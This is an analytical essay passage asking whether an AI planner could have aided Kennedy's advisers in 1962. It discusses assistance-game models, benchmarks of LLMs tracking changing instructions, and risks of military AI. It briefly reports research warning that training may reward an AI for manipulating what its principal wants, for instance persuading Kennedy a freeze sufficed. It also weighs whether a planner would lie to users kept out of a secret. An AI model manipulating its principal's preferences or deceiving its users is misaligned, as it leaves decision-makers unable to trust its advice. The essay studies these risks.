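*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard mathematical model of an assistant that is unsure what its principal wants. The model is a game with two players, a human and a robot. In each round, both see the state of the world, *s*, and choose their actions, *a*<sub>H</sub> and *a*<sub>R</sub>. Both then receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub>; θ), where θ (theta) stands for what the human cares about, such as the weights in the table. The human knows θ from the start, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities by watching the human.

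Since the players share a reward, the robot benefits from learning and the human benefits from teaching, even if teaching makes the human a little less efficient for a while. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for θ for the players to do as well as possible. A planner in the Cabinet Room designed this way would have a reason to find out what else Kennedy wanted, which would be a great improvement on taking "remove the missiles" as the whole goal.

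The model fails here because θ is "static". In another invented example, the planner starts with even odds on the two sets of weights in the table. Kennedy makes three remarks, each nine times likelier under the weights of 16 October. The planner multiplies the odds, 9 × 9 × 9, and becomes 99.9 per cent sure of those weights. Then Kennedy suggests offering the Jupiters, which is nine times likelier under the weights of 27 October. The planner is still 99 per cent sure of the old weights, because it can only treat the remark as a slip. If it had allowed a one-in-five chance that the weights had changed overnight, the same remark would have reduced its confidence to about 31 per cent.

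The ExComm also did not fit other assumptions of the model. It had more than a dozen members, and they disagreed. Robert Kennedy may have discovered his objection to a surprise attack only when he heard Ball's argument, in which case he did not know his own θ at the start. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that if some values cannot be measured against each other, there is no true reward function for the robot to learn. The allies' confidence and the shame of another Pearl Harbor may be such values, though President Kennedy still had to choose, and his choices implied at least a rough ranking.

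Later versions of the model relax some of these assumptions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, but the human's goal still stays the same from beginning to end. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the human's preferences change every round, as long as the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. They also prove fundamental limits on learning to assist someone whose preferences react to earlier rounds, as the advisers' did whenever an objection persuaded them.

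Their guarantees also apply to averages over many rounds, but Kennedy had only thirteen days. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, their general method needs ten thousand times as many rounds to cut the average shortfall to a tenth.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) comes closer to the ExComm's situation, because in its model the AI's actions can change what the human wants. This adds the danger that existing training methods may reward an AI for questionable influence. A planner that could not get the missiles out with a blockade might score well by persuading Kennedy that a freeze was enough.

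### Tests with changing instructions

Language models do not play this game explicitly when they answer a user, so researchers have to test whether they keep up with a changing request. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested an easier case, in which the goal stays the same but the user reveals it piece by piece. They ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. The models scored about 90 per cent on average when they received the whole instruction at once and 65 per cent when it arrived in pieces. They tended to guess the missing details, propose a finished answer too early, and then rely on it.

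Kennedy's advisers did something similar on 16 October, when they nearly settled on an air strike within about an hour. They recovered, partly because they corrected one another. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that the simulated users in these tests never corrected a model's wrong guesses. It attributes the loss more to misread intentions than to a lack of ability, and reports that rewriting the user's messages more clearly recovers much of it. An AI planner with a good human secretary might therefore do better than these scores suggest.

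Other tests change the request itself. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), a simulated user adds details, revises them, or switches to a related task. GPT 5.5 solved 99 per cent of a set of school maths problems when it received them whole, and 80.5 per cent after six such changes. Switching tasks lowered its score more than revising details did, to 87.5 per cent after two switches compared with 97 per cent after two revisions. On this evidence, a model would cope well if Kennedy changed the number of sorties, but less well if he switched from asking how to bomb the missiles to asking how to negotiate their removal.

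Discarded instructions also keep affecting a model's answers. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, added requirements to a conversation and later replaced or withdrew them. Claude Opus 4.7 gave fully correct answers to 59 per cent of the tasks when it saw only the final request, but to only 18 per cent in the hardest condition, which had many discarded requirements. The length of the conversation was not the main cause, because an equally long one without changes lowered a model's score very little.

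The researchers then had a separate program keep a list of the requirements still in force, which raised the average score from 0.37 to 0.47. A perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.55, still well below the 0.78 that the model reached without the confusing history. Such a list could have helped the Americans in October 1962, when the State Department's paper on a 50-sortie strike relied on an estimate that the Joint Staff later corrected. Even with a list, though, the discarded material can still affect the model's answer.

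Newer models also struggle, though the reason is less clear. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 181 website tasks and revised the goals midway. The models adjusted correctly to about two-thirds of the revisions but fully completed only 28 to 43 per cent of the tasks. The revisions do not explain all of these failures, since the tasks had many requirements and giving the models some of them late had mixed effects.

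The same caution applies to *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), where each conversation contains a vague request and two follow-ups. The best of nine models satisfied 69.6 per cent of the requests but completed only 39.8 per cent of the conversations. That gap is less alarming than it looks, because three independent requests, each with a 69.6 per cent chance of success, would all succeed only 34 per cent of the time. Ordinary errors add up quickly over a long exchange, and the ExComm's discussions were much longer than three turns.

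All these tests are easier than planning in October 1962 in one important way, because the user says when something has changed. Nobody announced on 22 October that the bombers were now part of the demand, or explained what had happened to the view that Kennedy could tolerate them.

### Options, consequences and objections

Current models can suggest things that nobody asked for. In the Taiwan game, GPT-4 proposed evacuation and aid plans that the human council had missed. Suggesting an option that does not fit the question is harder. On 16 October the question was how to get rid of the missiles, and McNamara's first blockade proposal would have left them all in Cuba. A planner that discarded every option that failed the stated aim would have rejected the blockade before Thompson could improve on it two days later.

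A planner could also have spelled out consequences that people prefer not to think through. In Gibson's view, the advisers stopped discussing an attack on operational missiles. A planner could have included that attack as the last step of every blockade plan, with the date when each site was likely to be ready. Somebody would still have had to respond to the warning, because in Payne's games the models sometimes described a danger accurately and then carried on anyway.

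Objections are more useful when the objector names the aim at risk. On 18 October, giving 24 hours' notice of the strike might have answered Ball's objection to a surprise attack. It would have answered McNamara's objection, which was about Russian deaths, only if the Russians used the time to leave. A planner that reported only a high risk for the strike would have hidden this difference, which was the best clue to improving the plan. Models readily explain their choices when asked, but the published crisis games do not measure whether the models' objections help people discover what they want.

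### Plans, audiences and secrets

On 23 October the ExComm planned to retaliate against a single anti-aircraft site if the Soviets shot down a U-2. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested models on broadly similar conditional instructions, in which a new requirement applies only if the model finds that a condition holds. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, meeting about 90 per cent of the requirements in the simpler tasks and 64 per cent in the longer ones.

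Yet a planner that followed the ExComm's instruction perfectly would have been dangerous, because Kennedy no longer thought it made sense by the time the Soviets shot down a U-2 on the 27th. The planner would have needed to record both the instruction and the reason for it, and to check whether the reason still held. It would also have had to tell Kennedy that he would soon lose the chance to strike by surprise, without treating this as a reason to strike. GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines in Payne's games gives reason to doubt that an AI planner would manage this.

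A planner would also have needed to know who had the authority to decide. If McCone had briefed it on the night of 20 October, it would have prepared for a 72-hour ultimatum that Kennedy never issued, and if Rusk had briefed it, it would have planned for a freeze. We can learn little about this problem from the tests of changing instructions, because each has a single user who always makes the final decision.

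An AI planner that took Kennedy's public speech at face value would have missed his private wish to see Castro gone. But including that wish in a draft for Moscow might have prevented a settlement.

The most awkward requirement would have been keeping secrets from some of the planner's own users. On the night of 27 October, some members of the ExComm knew about the assurance to Dobrynin and others, including Taylor, did not. Ordinary access controls could have kept Taylor from opening the wrong file. But if he had asked whether the Jupiters were still available to trade, the planner could have revealed the secret, lied to him, or refused to answer, which might have given the secret away. The simplest solution would have been a separate planner for those who knew. The other planner would then have kept working on plans without knowing about the assurance, much as Taylor did.

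### What military systems start from

Public accounts of military AI in 2025 and 2026 are mostly about finding targets and handling intelligence, and they reveal little about the aim given to planning software. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI could select targets faster than people could check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Checking a target is a different task from asking whether leaders still want to hit it. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes another use of AI, improving how officials process, verify and present warnings of a missile launch.

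The input would have mattered in 1962. Officers had designed the existing invasion plans to overthrow Castro, so software that began with those plans would have started from the wrong aim, and faster calculation would only have improved the plan for an invasion.

### Would it have helped?

The strongest argument for an AI planner is that it could have done routine checks that people did badly. A system that compared the Joint Staff's overnight estimate for the smallest strike with earlier air plans might have caught the estimate's omissions on the morning of 17 October. It could also have corrected General Carter when he misreported the intelligence estimate to Kennedy on the first evening of the crisis.

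A planner that kept track of every aim might also have reduced some human errors. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, names four errors that affect leaders of nuclear states: overconfidence, underestimating a plan's difficulty, trusting one's own judgement too much, and letting the most conspicuous aim crowd out the others. The last of these happened on 16 October, when the conspicuous aim of removing the missiles crowded out nearly everything else for most of the morning.

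Laying out the options clearly has its own risks, however. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2026, Slovic and Lin argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could help cause such a war by amplifying people's blind spots and overwhelming them with information. They draw on experiments from *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). In one, nearly 3,000 American adults considered an imaginary ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city would end sooner, with no more American soldiers killed. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent among people told it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 27.6 per cent among those told it would kill two million.

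The participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, so the comparison made people notice the difference in deaths. But support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent, because the smaller strike now looked moderate. Slovic and Lin conclude that accurate information is not enough to make people give suffering its proper weight. An AI planner that offered Kennedy five sizes of air strike, as the Joint Staff did, might have made the smallest look restrained in the same way. Adding the blockade and the trade to the list would have helped only if the planner treated them as alternatives to a strike.

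The experiment also complicates the common worry that a machine adviser would feel no fear. Fear of nuclear war clearly influenced Kennedy, and Ball and McCone accepted a trade after McNamara described where an invasion would lead. A planner can give general war a very low score, but it has no children to lose. But people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the size of a disaster, and fear can also lead people to favour an attack. On the last weekend LeMay wanted to strike because he feared he would soon lose the chance. The planner's lack of fear would have done less harm if the planner had left the president to judge how bad a war would be.

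False confidence seems the more serious danger. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report prepared with the help of AI falsely said that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The American military had already begun to plan a response, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes a more general problem, which is that peacetime data differ from crisis data. A model learns mostly from ordinary times, and the American estimators of September 1962 made much the same mistake when they judged Khrushchev by his past caution. An AI planner with the same files would probably have been wrong too, and it might have made its estimate look more precise by stating it as a percentage.

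Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is probably right that AI will not start a nuclear war by itself anytime soon. But neither the agreement nor that prediction offers much protection against bad advice. An AI planner in the ExComm would not have launched any weapons itself, but it could still have persuaded people who could launch them.

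It is harder to judge whether speed would have helped. A faster planner might have found Rusk's private assurance days earlier, or noticed on 20 October that there was still time to speak to the Turks. But the Americans also benefited from being slow. The advisers needed several days to find the faults in the air strike plan, and the blockade gave Khrushchev time to look for a way out. If a machine had given Kennedy a convincing plan for a strike by Wednesday morning, he would have had it a day before his advisers began to turn against the idea.
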